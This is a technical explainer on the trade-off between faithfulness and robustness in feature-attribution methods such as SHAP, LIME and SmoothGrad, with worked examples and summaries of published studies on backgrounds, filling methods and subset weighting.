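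Tuning each input separately can make R worse. If we apply the 0.9 rule to C-LIME on x³, the widest acceptable noise is about a quarter of x, so the three inputs get widths of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.74. The scores become 3.2, 12.7 and 28.7, each 6 percent above the gradient. F is 3.3 and R rises from 1764 to about 1987, so the explanations are less faithful and less robust than the raw gradient. They all meet the same standard of adherence, but the changing width increases the differences between them.

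R² is also a poor target where the model's slope is zero. For x² at x = 0, C-LIME finds the correct slope of 0 at any noise width. But a horizontal line explains none of the variation in the output, so its R² is zero however narrow the noise, and a user who required an R² of 0.9 would reject the correct explanation.

The choice of kernel width remains open. *Green LIME* (2025), which applies the statistical design of experiments to LIME, counted more than a thousand articles that mention LIME by its full name in their title, abstract or keywords. Yet it says that what counts as a reasonable width is still under discussion, citing *OptiLIME* as one proposal, and notes that separate runs can give conflicting results.

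## When does a method without a hyperparameter miss the frontier?

Tadesse and colleagues added SHAP to their plots of F against R, where it appears as a single dot for each function. For some functions, SHAP had higher losses than other methods. In the text, they call the missing hyperparameter only "one potential reason" for this. They are firmer in the caption, which reads as though SHAP offers only one explanation because it has no hyperparameter, and as though that explanation is not optimal.

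A method without a hyperparameter gives only one explanation, but that explanation can still be optimal. The raw gradient and the constant mean gradient have no hyperparameter, and they are the two ends of the frontier. SmoothGrad has one, yet for x³ it is off the frontier at every noise width above zero. SHAP must therefore miss the frontier for some other reason.

### Contributions and rates of change

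The more likely cause is that SHAP and F measure different things. A SHAP score is a feature's contribution to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the background data, while a gradient is the rate at which the output changes with the feature.

Linear models show the difference most plainly. For a model with weights βᵢ, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the SHAP score of feature i as

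φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the feature's average in the background data. The formula holds for the usual version of SHAP, which fills in absent features without regard to the known ones. A second version takes the known features into account, and there the formula requires independent features.

For f(x) = 3x, with the inputs 1, 2 and 3 also serving as the background, the gradient is 3 everywhere, so the raw gradient has F = 0 and R = 0. The SHAP scores are −3, 0 and 3, which give F = 45 and R = 108. SHAP does worse on both losses even though this model has no trade-off between them. Its scores are still correct as contributions. An applicant with an average income gets a score of zero for income, however heavily the model weighs it, because an average income does not move the output away from the average.

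For x³ at the same inputs, the average output is 12, so the SHAP scores are 1 − 12 = −11, 8 − 12 = −4 and 27 − 12 = 15. These scores give F = 596 and R = 2172, while the raw gradient gives F = 0 and R = 1764. The x³ figures and those for the test functions below are not from the paper by Tadesse and colleagues.

The difference in means accounts for 588 of the 596, because the SHAP scores average 0, the gradients average 14, and 3 × 14² = 588. The other 8 comes from small differences between their deviations from the mean, which are −11, −4 and 15 for SHAP and −11, −2 and 13 for the gradients. With one feature, or with a full grid of inputs that also serves as the background, each feature's SHAP scores sum to zero over the inputs. SHAP then fails the first part of the frontier test for every model whose mean gradient is not zero.

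Adding 14 to each score corrects the mean and lowers F to 8. R stays at 2172 because a shift does not affect differences. The raw gradient still does better on both losses.

R is high for a reason of its own. SHAP scores add up to the output minus the average output, so when the outputs at two inputs differ, the scores must differ too. With D features, this gives

‖wₙ − wₘ‖² ≥ (f(xₙ) − f(xₘ))² / D

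for any two inputs n and m. R therefore has a floor that depends on how much the outputs vary, while the R of the raw gradient depends on how much the slopes vary. A steep linear model has widely varying outputs and a constant slope, so SHAP has to be far less robust than the gradient there. This holds for any attribution whose scores add up in this way, and for any similarity weights in R.

### Does this account for the published result?

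The same calculation is possible for most of the test functions, because they are sums with one term per feature. A feature's exact SHAP score is then its term minus that term's average. The table is for inputs spread evenly from −5 to 5, which also serve as the background. It compares SHAP's F with the best constant's, and SHAP's R with the raw gradient's.

| Term for each feature | SHAP's F ÷ best constant's F | SHAP's R ÷ raw gradient's R |
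|---|---|---|
| x³ | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| sin x | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| x + sin 3x | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| x²/10 + sin 3x | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| eˣ | 0.25 | 1 |
| sin(e^(x/10)) | 77 | 59 |

The best constant dominates SHAP wherever the middle column exceeds 1, since the constant also has R = 0. The only remaining function is eˣ, where the raw gradient dominates SHAP because it has the same R and a lower F. SHAP therefore misses the frontier for all six functions.

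This agrees with what Tadesse and colleagues report, as far as their wording allows a comparison. They give no figures for SHAP's losses in the text, and the caption's phrase "not optimal for all the functions" could mean never optimal or not always optimal. They also don't state which background data they used. For sums of one-feature terms, a different background adds the same amount to all of a feature's scores, so R does not change, and the constant would still dominate SHAP in every row except eˣ.

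Sampling error is an unlikely explanation. SHAP often estimates its scores from a random sample of feature subsets, but three features have only eight subsets, few enough to evaluate them all. The choice of subsets also shouldn't matter when a model adds up one term per feature, because each feature's contribution is the same whichever other features are already known.

Suppose we give SHAP the hyperparameters it lacks by letting the user multiply all scores by a factor and add a constant. This works fairly well for the inputs 1, 2 and 3, where a factor of about 0.9 and a constant of 14 give scores of 4.2, 10.4 and 27.4, with F = 4 and R = 1740. It doesn't help on the interval from −5 to 5, because the outputs there have no correlation with the slopes. The cube of x rises steadily from −125 to 125, while its slope falls from 75 to 0 and climbs back to 75. Any nonzero multiple of the SHAP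 scores therefore adds error, so the best factor is zero, which gives every input the same score.

The other functions follow a simple rule. For a smooth one-feature function on inputs spread evenly from a to b,

cov(f, f′) = (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a) · [ (f(a) + f(b))/2 − mean of f ]

The covariance is zero whenever the mean output lies halfway between the outputs at the two ends, as it does for x³, sin x and x + sin 3x. For sin(e^(x/10)) the covariance is negative, so the SHAP scores tend to be high where the slope is low. Of these functions, eˣ is the only one for which adding the mean gradient to the SHAP scores gives the raw gradient exactly, because eˣ is its own derivative.

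The exponential also gives the clearest evidence that methods don't miss the frontier simply because they lack a hyperparameter. On the exponential, SmoothGrad gets worse on both losses as its noise widens. Beyond a noise width of about 0.86, SHAP has lower F and R than SmoothGrad, even though only SmoothGrad has a hyperparameter.

### Where SHAP is the faithful end

Tadesse and colleagues themselves describe SHAP as a method that focuses on faithfulness. That is hard to reconcile with its high F unless faithfulness has more than one meaning. Two propositions by Yeh and colleagues show which meaning fits SHAP.

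For a given input, finding the scores with the lowest infidelity is an ordinary least-squares problem. With I as the random perturbation, the best scores are

Φ* = ( E[ I Iᵀ ] )⁻¹ · E[ I · (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]

Here I Iᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of I. Yeh and colleagues write the result equivalently as a weighted average of integrated gradients. The formula requires E[I Iᵀ], the average of this table, to have an inverse, which means that the perturbations must vary enough to separate the features. If income and debt always changed in the same proportion, the data would determine their joint effect but not how to divide it between them.

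The best scores, multiplied by the input, are the Shapley values when the perturbation sets a random group of features to zero. With d features in total, a particular group of k features has a probability proportional to

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of groups of that size. Groups with one feature, or all but one, get the most weight. When k equals d the expression is infinite, which in effect forces the scores to predict the removal of all features exactly.

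The model f = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3) shows how the Shapley values arise. The output is 6, and removing either feature, or both, lowers it by 6. The two contributions must add up to 6, and each should be as close to 6 as that allows, so both are 3. Dividing these by the inputs gives scores of 1.5 and 1, whereas the gradient is (3, 2). The next table compares the predictions.

| Change | True change in output | Predicted from SHAP | Predicted from the gradient |
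|---|---|---|---|
| Remove x₁ | −6 | −3 | −6 |
| Remove x₂ | −6 | −3 | −6 |
| Remove both | −6 | −6 | −12 |
| Raise x₁ by 0.1 | +0.3 | +0.15 | +0.3 |

F tests only small changes, so the gradient scores better on it than SHAP. The gradient predicts the effect of a small change correctly, while SHAP's prediction is off by half. SHAP's attributions do add up to the correct total, and the gradient's add up to twice that, but F doesn't measure this difference.

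If we measure faithfulness by this infidelity, SHAP is the most faithful point on the frontier. When the table of products has an inverse, SHAP's scores are the only ones that minimize infidelity, so no other attribution can dominate SHAP. The table has no inverse when a feature's value is already zero, because removing that feature changes nothing and leaves its score undetermined. SHAP also loses this guarantee under other perturbations, such as removing square patches from an image.

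Under function matching, SHAP can have zero faithfulness loss and still miss the frontier. With a zero background and division by x, its scores in the running example are 1, 4 and 9, which have no function-matching loss. With a single feature, these are the only scores without loss, so no other attribution dominates them. With several features, other scores can also have zero loss. For the sum of two cubes at the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1), the SHAP scores after division are (1, 4) and (4, 1), which match both outputs of 9. The score (3, 3) at both inputs also matches them, since 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 9. This constant score dominates SHAP because it has R = 0, while SHAP has R = 36.

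### Does any method suit every neighbourhood?

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) extended this way of thinking to eight methods in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showing that each fits a simple model g to the complex model f in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in how they alter the input and what g is meant to match. In the table below, KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that estimates scores by weighted regression, and occlusion removes one feature at a time.

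| Method | How it alters the input | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | adds Gaussian noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | adds Gaussian noise | gradients |
| Raw gradient | adds vanishingly small noise | gradients |
| Integrated gradients | scales the whole input by a random factor from 0 to 1 | gradients |
| Gradient × input | scales the whole input by a factor just below 1 | gradients |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | switches features off | outputs |

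They then proved what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let G be the class of simple models, such as linear ones, and ℓ the loss between f and g at a point. The distance from f to the class is the smallest worst-case loss that any simple model can achieve:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of ( max over x of ℓ(f, g, x) )

For any explanation that fits f well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest loss is at least d(f, G). This is because no simple model has a worst-case loss below d(f, G). Every explanation therefore has a point where its loss is at least that large, and we can choose a neighbourhood that contains that point. The theorem assumes only that the loss is zero exactly when the two models agree throughout the neighbourhood.

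The best straight-line approximation to x³ between 1 and 3 is off by about 3 somewhere in that range. The tangent at x = 2, which is 12x − 16, is off by only 0.06 at x = 2.1 but by 7 at x = 3. If f is linear, the distance from f to the best line is zero, so the theorem imposes no constraint and one explanation can be right everywhere.

The theorem does not justify SHAP's position on the plots, because it proves that every explanation fails in some neighbourhood, not that every explanation is best in one. For example, at x = 2, a line through the correct output with slope −50 fits x³ worse than the tangent in every neighbourhood between 1 and 3. Once the user has fixed the neighbourhood and the loss, as in F, there is a best explanation, and Han and colleagues say so.

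Their experiments illustrate this on two datasets, one with 2,938 World Health Organization observations on life expectancy and 20 features, the other with 9,871 home-equity credit applications and 24 features. In one test, they altered the features that each method ranked as least important, which should barely change the output if the ranking is good. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the raw gradient did best. The choice of perturbation in a benchmark can therefore determine in advance which method does best.

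For continuous features, Han and colleagues recommend methods that add noise, because they think a method should recover a linear model's weights. SmoothGrad and the raw gradient do this, but KernelSHAP with a zero background returns each weight multiplied by its input, which is the feature's contribution rather than the output's rate of change. Han and colleagues show that changing the loss function fixes this for linear models, though not in general. For sin x at x = π, for instance, setting x to zero leaves the output at 0, so SHAP's score is 0 even though the slope is −1. Choosing a method by whether it recovers weights assumes that the user wants rates, so someone who wants to know what pushed an applicant's score above the average has no reason to accept that criterion.

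Fixing the neighbourhood first also poses a practical difficulty. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) constructs a high-dimensional example in which a linear explanation can achieve a remotely reasonable error only in an extremely small region. A user could specify such a region, but it might contain hardly any realistic inputs. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports more encouraging results on ordinary datasets, where explanations generally became more accurate as the neighbourhood narrowed. The exception was COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, where the model had little local structure to capture. For one dataset, the paper's theoretical guarantee requires around 10¹¹ samples, although about 1,000 were enough in practice.

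### What contributions leave open about local behaviour

Han and colleagues show that an explanation must fail in some neighbourhood. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) argue that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail in the neighbourhood of the input the user asked about.

The result covers attributions that, like SHAP, have both completeness, here relative to the average output over the background, and *linearity*. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own term.

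Suppose a user wants to tell two possibilities apart, for example that the output rises with income near this applicant or that it falls. The user looks only at the attribution and decides. Specificity is the chance of a correct decision when the first possibility is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second, each in the worst case over all models that fit the description. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

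specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves equality, so no rule for reading the attribution has a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem has two premises. Some of the background data must lie outside the neighbourhood, which is nearly always true. The model class must also be rich enough to contain functions that combine any local behaviour of interest with simple linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

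The running example shows why the theorem holds. With the inputs 1, 2 and 3 as background, the SHAP score at x = 2 is 8 minus the average of the three outputs, or −4. If the model stays the same near 2 but its output at 3 changes from 27 to 15, the score at 2 becomes 0. If the output at 3 is instead 3, the score becomes 4. The slope at 2 is 12 in all three cases. Conversely, another model could have the same outputs of 1, 8 and 27 but a slope of −12 at x = 2, and its SHAP score there would still be −4. Dividing the score by something or adding something to it can't help, since the original score is the same for both models.

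This statement concerns what a user can infer when the model could be almost anything. It implies that SHAP's faithfulness loss has no general limit, because the model's behaviour far from an input can push the score at that input arbitrarily far from the gradient. It doesn't by itself explain Tadesse and colleagues' dots, because their test functions are fixed formulas.

Bilodeau and colleagues also study very simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that at x = 1, the SHAP score and the slope have different signs in 25 to 50 percent of these models. The paper requires the background average of Xⁿ to lie between 1/2 and 1, but the result also needs a condition on the average of X. For n = 2 and a background split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, the signs differ in about 31 percent of models. If the whole background sits at 0.87, close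 to the input, they differ in only about 1 percent.

### Was SHAP no better than guessing in practice?

Bilodeau and colleagues tested the theory on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks per dataset and explained 20 test examples for each network. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and asked whether increasing the feature raises the output more than decreasing it does, and whether the output is more sensitive to the feature than it is in 80 percent of comparable cases.

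SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On some tabular tasks, the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

Part of SHAP's poor result may come from how the test read the scores. To judge direction, the test treated a high score as a sign that increasing the feature raises the output. For a linear model with a positive weight, SHAP gives a negative score to every input below the background average. The test would therefore be wrong for roughly half the inputs, even though dividing the score by xᵢ − μᵢ would recover the weight exactly. Consistent with this, integrated gradients generally did worse with each feature's average as the reference point than with its minimum. No input lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the sign of the score can't contradict the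 sign of the weight. The experiment is good evidence against reading SHAP scores as directions, which people do, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no local information about models trained on real data.

As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. They estimate that about 20,000 model evaluations are enough to check whether any of 10 pixels in a watermark affects the output by more than 1 percent, with perfect specificity and a sensitivity above 90 percent. This approach requires a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

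### Is the gradient exempt?

Bilodeau and colleagues contrast SHAP with the raw gradient, which they prove can always detect whether a model reacts to a feature within a sufficiently small neighbourhood. The printed proposition uses one neighbourhood size for the whole class of models. This fails for a rich class, because a model can be flat at the input and rise steeply just beside it. The claim holds if the size may depend on the model, or if the class limits how sharply its models can bend.

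Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the models consistent with a given prediction, then keep only those that also share the explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex, as measured by how well its members can fit random labels. By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but become informative when the functions have small gradients and low curvature. SHAP is likewise uninformative about decision trees in general, but becomes informative when the trees are shallow.

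*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents functions that a linear attribution cannot capture even though they have only a single group of correlated features. It argues that failure on such simple functions is more surprising than failure on complex ones, and proposes scoring groups of features together. It also objects that Bilodeau and colleagues offer no clear way forward. That is a little unfair, since they propose querying the model directly.

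Günther and colleagues suggest that developers publish more than the scores, such as a guarantee about the model's curvature or a region in which the explanation remains valid. In the running example, a user who knows only that the slope is 12 at x = 2 can't be certain of anything about the output at 2.5. If the developer also guarantees that the second derivative stays between −18 and 18, the slope can't reach zero before 2.67, so the user knows that raising x from 2 to 2.5 will raise the output. The user could not conclude this from the SHAP score of −4, even with the guarantee. A model with outputs of 1, 8 and 27 at the three inputs must rise somewhere between 2 and 3, but the user can't work out those outputs from the score alone.

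## Does SHAP have hyperparameters, and do they move it along the trade-off?

SHAP has hyperparameters, but most of SHAP's settings do not trade faithfulness for robustness. Mishra and colleagues count LIME's number of samples and the baseline in integrated gradients as hyperparameters, and SHAP users also choose a number of samples and a baseline. The documentation of Alibi, a software library that includes its own version of SHAP, calls two of the settings "hyperparameters".

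### What the user chooses

The Shapley formula averages the effect of revealing a feature over all sets of features that might already be known. It is easier to see what a user can change if we group those sets by size. With M features, let Δⱼ be the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all sets S of j − 1 other features. Then the score of feature i is

φᵢ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

so every set size has the same weight. The formula needs v(S), the expected output when only the features in S are known. Most models cannot run with missing values, so the user has to decide what to put in their place.

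*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) distinguishes three common ways to fill in absent features: use values from a single baseline input, average over values from the whole background (*marginal* filling), or average only over values that are plausible given the known features (*conditional* filling). Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional filling, but then assume independent features to simplify the calculation, which turns it into marginal filling. KernelSHAP, the regression-based version, fills in from a fixed reference by default, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. For tree models, the SHAP library offers either marginal filling or a version that uses the number of training samples on each path through the tree instead of a separate background.

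The remaining settings concern how SHAP values are estimated. The SHAP documentation lists the background data, the number of samples and a regularisation setting among the attributes of the library's kernel explainer. Alibi's default number of feature subsets is 2M + 2048 for M features, which is enough to cover every subset for up to 11 features. With 15 features, there are 32,768 subsets and the default is 2078. The R package kernelshap computes exact values, given the background data, for up to eight features and samples subsets when there are more.

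### Changing the background

With marginal filling, changing the background shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount if the model adds up separate feature effects (see the previous section). The table shows this for the running example, f(x) = x³ at the inputs 1, 2 and 3. This and the other small examples in this section are hand calculations, not published results.

| Background inputs | Average output | Scores | F | R |
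|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 12 | −11, −4, 15 | 596 | 2172 |
| 2 | 8 | −7, 0, 19 | 308 | 2172 |
| 0 | 0 | 1, 8, 27 | 20 | 2172 |
| −1.26 | −2 | 3, 10, 29 | 8 | 2172 |

The choice of background changes F by a factor of 75 but does not change R. The raw gradient still dominates every row. The only merit of −1.26 as a background for this model is that it happens to correct the mean, but someone who looked only at faithfulness might conclude that it is a good choice.

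When features interact, the background can affect R as well. Take f = x₁x₂ and a single baseline b. Revealing the first feature before the second changes the output from b₁b₂ to x₁b₂, and revealing it after the second changes the output from b₁x₂ to x₁x₂. The average of the two changes is

φ₁ = (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ + b₂) / 2

The second feature's baseline now multiplies the first feature's value, so the baseline's effect differs between inputs. The results below are for the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1), with the same baseline value for both features.

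| Baseline | Scores at (1, 2) | Scores at (2, 1) | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| −0.3 | 1.1, 0.8 | 0.8, 1.1 | 1.68 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 8 | 4 |

Moving the baseline between roughly −0.3 and 0 lowers one loss and raises the other. Outside that range, moving it further away makes both losses worse. The mean gradient, 1.5 for each feature, has F = 1 and R = 0 and dominates all four rows, so even the baselines within that range are far from the frontier.

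The lower bound on R from the previous section limits how robust SHAP can be with any shared background or with conditional filling, because in both cases all inputs share the same starting value. With one feature, R equals that bound, so it stays at 2172 in the running example.

### How large should the background be?

In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested how much SHAP scores depend on which background inputs the user happens to draw. They used 44,918 intensive-care admissions from a Boston hospital and trained a small neural network to predict which patients would die. For each of several background sizes from 100 to 1000, they drew 100 random backgrounds from the training data and explained the same 13,476 admissions with each.

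The scores varied much less with larger backgrounds. For age, the variance summed over the admissions fell from 153 with 100 background inputs to 22 with 500 and 11 with 1000. Dividing these sums by the number of admissions gives a typical standard deviation for one patient's age score of about 0.11 with 100 inputs and 0.03 with 1000. The model's output is a probability, so an error of 0.11 is large. Summed over all 21 features, the variance fell by a factor of about 13, somewhat more than the factor of 10 expected from ordinary sampling error.

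Yuan and colleagues also ranked the features by the sum of their absolute scores over all admissions. They split each ranking into quarters and compared the rankings from different backgrounds. As the background grew from 100 to 1000, agreement on which features belonged in each quarter rose from 0.87 to 0.92 (where 1 is full agreement), and agreement on the exact order of neighbouring features rose from 0.43 to 0.64. By both measures, the top and bottom quarters were more stable than the middle. A user can therefore trust a statement that a feature is among the most important more than a statement that it ranks fourth instead of fifth.

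These results come from one dataset and one network, and they measure how stable an explanation is across backgrounds, whereas R compares different inputs under the same settings. For a model with separate feature effects, an unlucky background shifts a feature's scores equally for every input, so R doesn't change. The shift can still change the ranking, because it changes the sum of the scores' absolute values. In the running example, that sum is 30 with the background 1, 2 and 3, and 36 with the background 0.

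R gets worse if the user draws a new background for each explanation, because the errors then no longer cancel. With 100 inputs drawn at random from 1, 2 and 3 each time, the expected R in the running example rises by about 14, less than 1 percent. So a larger background mainly makes explanations more repeatable, and the computation grows in proportion to its size. The library's SHAP documentation describes 100 to 1000 random samples as a good size, which includes the whole range over which Yuan and colleagues found such large differences.

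The composition of the background data matters as well as its size. Only about 9 percent of the admissions in Yuan and colleagues' data ended in death. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) proposes balancing the classes, and demonstrates the method on data from the same hospital. If half of the background patients had died, the average predicted risk in the background would normally be much higher. A patient's scores would then have to add up to a lower total, even though the patient and the model were the same. The user would be asking a different question with each background, so can't choose between them on repeatability alone.

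### Filling in absent features

For marginal filling and for a single baseline, Lin and colleagues prove an upper limit on how fast SHAP scores can change. If the model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance and there are d features, then

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖

The background does not appear in this bound. The bound depends on how fast the output changes, not how fast the slope changes, so for some models SHAP is more robust than the raw gradient. For f(x) = sin(1000x)/1000, the gradient varies between −1 and 1, while SHAP scores for different inputs never differ by more than 0.002.

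Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative, and for simple models they are. If the model adds up separate feature effects, the scores change by at most L per unit, so with 100 features the bound is at least 20 times too high.

For conditional filling, they replace L in the bound with L + 2BM, where B is the maximum size of the output and M (here not the number of features) measures how quickly the plausible values of the absent features change with the known ones. If the features are independent, M is zero and the two bounds are equal. In a test on simulated data with four features, two of them identical, SHAP did change more under random perturbations with conditional filling than with the other two kinds of filling.

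Conditional filling can also lower R. Suppose a model computes 3x₁, and the data contain a second feature x₂ that always equals x₁. At the inputs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), marginal filling gives the first feature scores of −3, 0 and 3 and the second feature zero. Because the two features carry the same information, conditional filling gives both of them −1.5, 0 and 1.5. This lowers F from 45 to 36 and R from 108 to 54.

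Which filling method is more robust depends on which inputs one compares. When both features move together, as they do in the data, the scores change by 2.1 per unit of distance with marginal filling and by 1.5 with conditional filling. When the features may move separately, the fastest possible change is 3 with marginal filling and about 3.4 with conditional filling. Random perturbations, such as those in the test by Lin and colleagues, include separate movements, which can produce unrealistic inputs such as a loan applicant whose monthly and yearly incomes disagree. A user who cares only about realistic neighbours may therefore find conditional filling more robust.

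Conditional filling also protects against some changes to the model. Lin and colleagues compared two models that used different members of the identical pair but gave the same output for all realistic inputs. The two models' SHAP scores were nearly equal with conditional filling but could differ greatly with marginal filling. This protection reduces faithfulness as F defines it. The gradients of 3x₁ and 3x₂ are (3, 0) and (0, 3), so if both models receive the same scores, those scores cannot match both gradients. Someone who wants to know which feature the model uses therefore has reason to prefer marginal filling.

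Lin and colleagues also confirmed the effect of the model itself by training networks with different strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small and so tends to limit L. On a dataset of 4898 white wines with 11 features, they computed SHAP exactly from all 2048 subsets. More weight decay made the scores steadier with every kind of filling and had little effect on accuracy. The same pattern appeared for three image datasets, although strong weight decay reduced accuracy on the largest images.

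### More subsets only reduce the error

Sampling more subsets brings the estimated scores closer to the exact Shapley values for the chosen background and filling. In a test by Lundberg and Lee with 200 repeated estimates at each sample size, KernelSHAP needed fewer model evaluations than direct sampling of the Shapley formula to reach similar accuracy. If the errors in the estimated scores are independent, with mean zero and variance s², they add N·d·s² to the expected F and 2N(N − 1)·d·s² to the expected R, for N inputs and d features. More subsets therefore lower both expected losses toward those of exact SHAP.

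*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) proposes BayesSHAP, which attaches an uncertainty interval to every KernelSHAP score to help the user decide when to stop sampling. After a small first batch, a formula estimates how many more samples would narrow the interval to a chosen width. The total grows with the inverse square of the width, so halving the interval takes four times as many samples. For images of a handwritten 4, the number needed ranged from 200 to 5,000 for the loosest setting and up to 20,000 for stricter ones.

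Slack and colleagues checked the intervals by computing them from 100 samples and counting how often they contained the value from 10,000 samples. The 95 percent intervals contained it between 87.9 and 98.4 percent of the time. They were too narrow on both tabular datasets, with 87.9 percent for criminal reoffending and 89.6 percent for German credit applications, so they somewhat overstate certainty there.

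BayesSHAP and its counterpart for LIME were on average 53 percent more stable than the originals, as measured by the largest change in the scores relative to the distance between nearby inputs (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure). The improvement was significant in every comparison except BayesSHAP on the credit data. But it does not reflect a new balance between F and R, because for the same samples and weights, BayesSHAP's central estimate equals the KernelSHAP score that Slack and colleagues compare it with. The gain probably comes from BayesSHAP's sampling procedure, which concentrates on subsets where the current estimate is least certain and so leaves less noise in the scores.

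Regularisation is different because it can change the result that the estimates approach. Lundberg and Lee prove that the regression gives Shapley values only with no penalty on the scores. But they also found that regularisation made estimates from few samples more accurate, and Alibi offers several rules for choosing it automatically. The usual penalty sets the scores of weak features to zero. If the scores must still add up to the same total, the other scores have to make up the difference, which can raise R. For example, if two features' scores change by 3 and 1 between two inputs, the squared difference is 9 + 1 = 10. If the first feature's score has to change by the full 4 instead, the squared difference is 16.

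### Changing the weights on subset sizes

SHAP gives every subset size the same weight, and Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, make those weights adjustable. The score becomes

φᵢ = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w_MΔ_M

with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. The user supplies a measure of quality, and the method selects the weights that score best on it.

One of their cases shows why equal weights can be a poor choice. The model is 1.5x₁ + x₂, and the features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. At the input (1, −2) the output is −0.5. The expected output is 2.1 given only the first feature and −3.8 given only the second, so the first feature alone gives a better prediction. But the SHAP scores are 2.7 and −3.2, which rank the second feature higher by magnitude. Putting all the weight on Δ₂, the effect of revealing a feature last, gives scores of 3.3 and −2.6, which rank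 the features correctly by this standard.

Kwon and Zou measured quality by revealing features from the highest to the lowest absolute score and adding up the error in the predicted output at each step. In a simulation with 100 correlated features, they compared this total with the error from estimating the scores. Lower is better in both columns.

| Weights | Error in recovering the output | Estimation error |
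|---|---|---|
| Equal (SHAP) | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| All on the last feature revealed | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

WeightedSHAP recovered the output far better than SHAP, but its scores were noisier. The user can adjust this trade-off, which resembles the one between faithfulness and robustness. However, the estimation error would disappear with enough computation, while R would not. On four regression and four classification datasets, Kwon and Zou chose among 13 sets of weights and again recovered the output faster than SHAP. Equal weights were among the 13, so WeightedSHAP could not do worse than SHAP on the chosen measure, apart from errors in estimating it. Accuracy also improved, which is more informative because they had not optimised the weights for it. On a fraud dataset, WeightedSHAP needed only 14 features to score 0.995 out of 1 on a standard measure of classification,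 a level that SHAP's ranking never reached.

The weights would make no difference for most of the test functions in the comparison by Tadesse and colleagues. These functions add up separate feature effects, so when the features are independent, all the Δⱼ are equal and every weighted average of them gives the same value.

When features interact, the weights can bring SHAP to the frontier. For x₁x₂ with a baseline of zero, revealing a feature first has no effect, and revealing it last changes the output by 2 at both (1, 2) and (2, 1). Weights of 1/4 on the first step and 3/4 on the last therefore give every feature a score of 1.5, the mean gradient. But this requires using the same weights for both inputs. Kwon and Zou define their measure separately for each input, so the best weights can differ between inputs. If (1, 2) had all its weight on the last step and (2, 1) kept equal weights, every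 feature would score 2 at the first input and 1 at the second, and R would rise from 0 to 4.

The bounds of Lin and colleagues give another reason to change the weights. They study the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset the same weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every subset *size* the same weight. Their main theorem limits the change in both values to 2√d · L per unit of distance. A separate lemma implies a tighter limit for the Banzhaf value, although they do not draw this conclusion. The lemma limits the change in the scores to 2/2^(d/2) times the combined change in the outputs for all 2^d subsets. If no output changes by more than e, the combined change is at most 2^(d/2) · e, so the scores change by at most 2e. With a single baseline or marginal filling, the limit is therefore 2L per unit of distance for any number of features, compared with 6.3L for the Shapley value with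 10 features. These are worst cases, and the actual difference may be much smaller.

### A baseline that follows the input

One can build a version of SHAP that does trade faithfulness for robustness in the running example. Instead of sharing one background, each input gets its own baseline, a distance h below it, and the user divides the resulting score by h:

score = ( f(x) − f(x − h) ) / h

This is the average gradient between the baseline and the input. It has the same units as the gradient, which removes one of SHAP's main disadvantages on F. Each input also has its own starting output, so the lower bound on R no longer applies. As h shrinks, the score approaches the raw gradient, even when features interact. For x₁x₂, for example, the first feature's score is x₂ − h/2, and its gradient is x₂.

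With h = 1, the scores for x³ are 1, 7 and 19. R falls from the raw gradient's 1764 to 1008, and F rises from 0 to 93. This is a trade, but an inefficient one, because the point on the frontier with the same R has an F of about 17.5.

The baseline's direction from the input matters a great deal. The cubic is flatter below each input than above it, so a baseline below the input makes the scores smaller and more alike. With the baseline 1 above each input, the scores are 7, 19 and 37, and both losses are worse than the raw gradient's. Averaging the scores from both sides gives 4, 13 and 28, and R returns to 1764, as with SmoothGrad on the cubic. So h, like the noise width, has no fixed effect on the balance.

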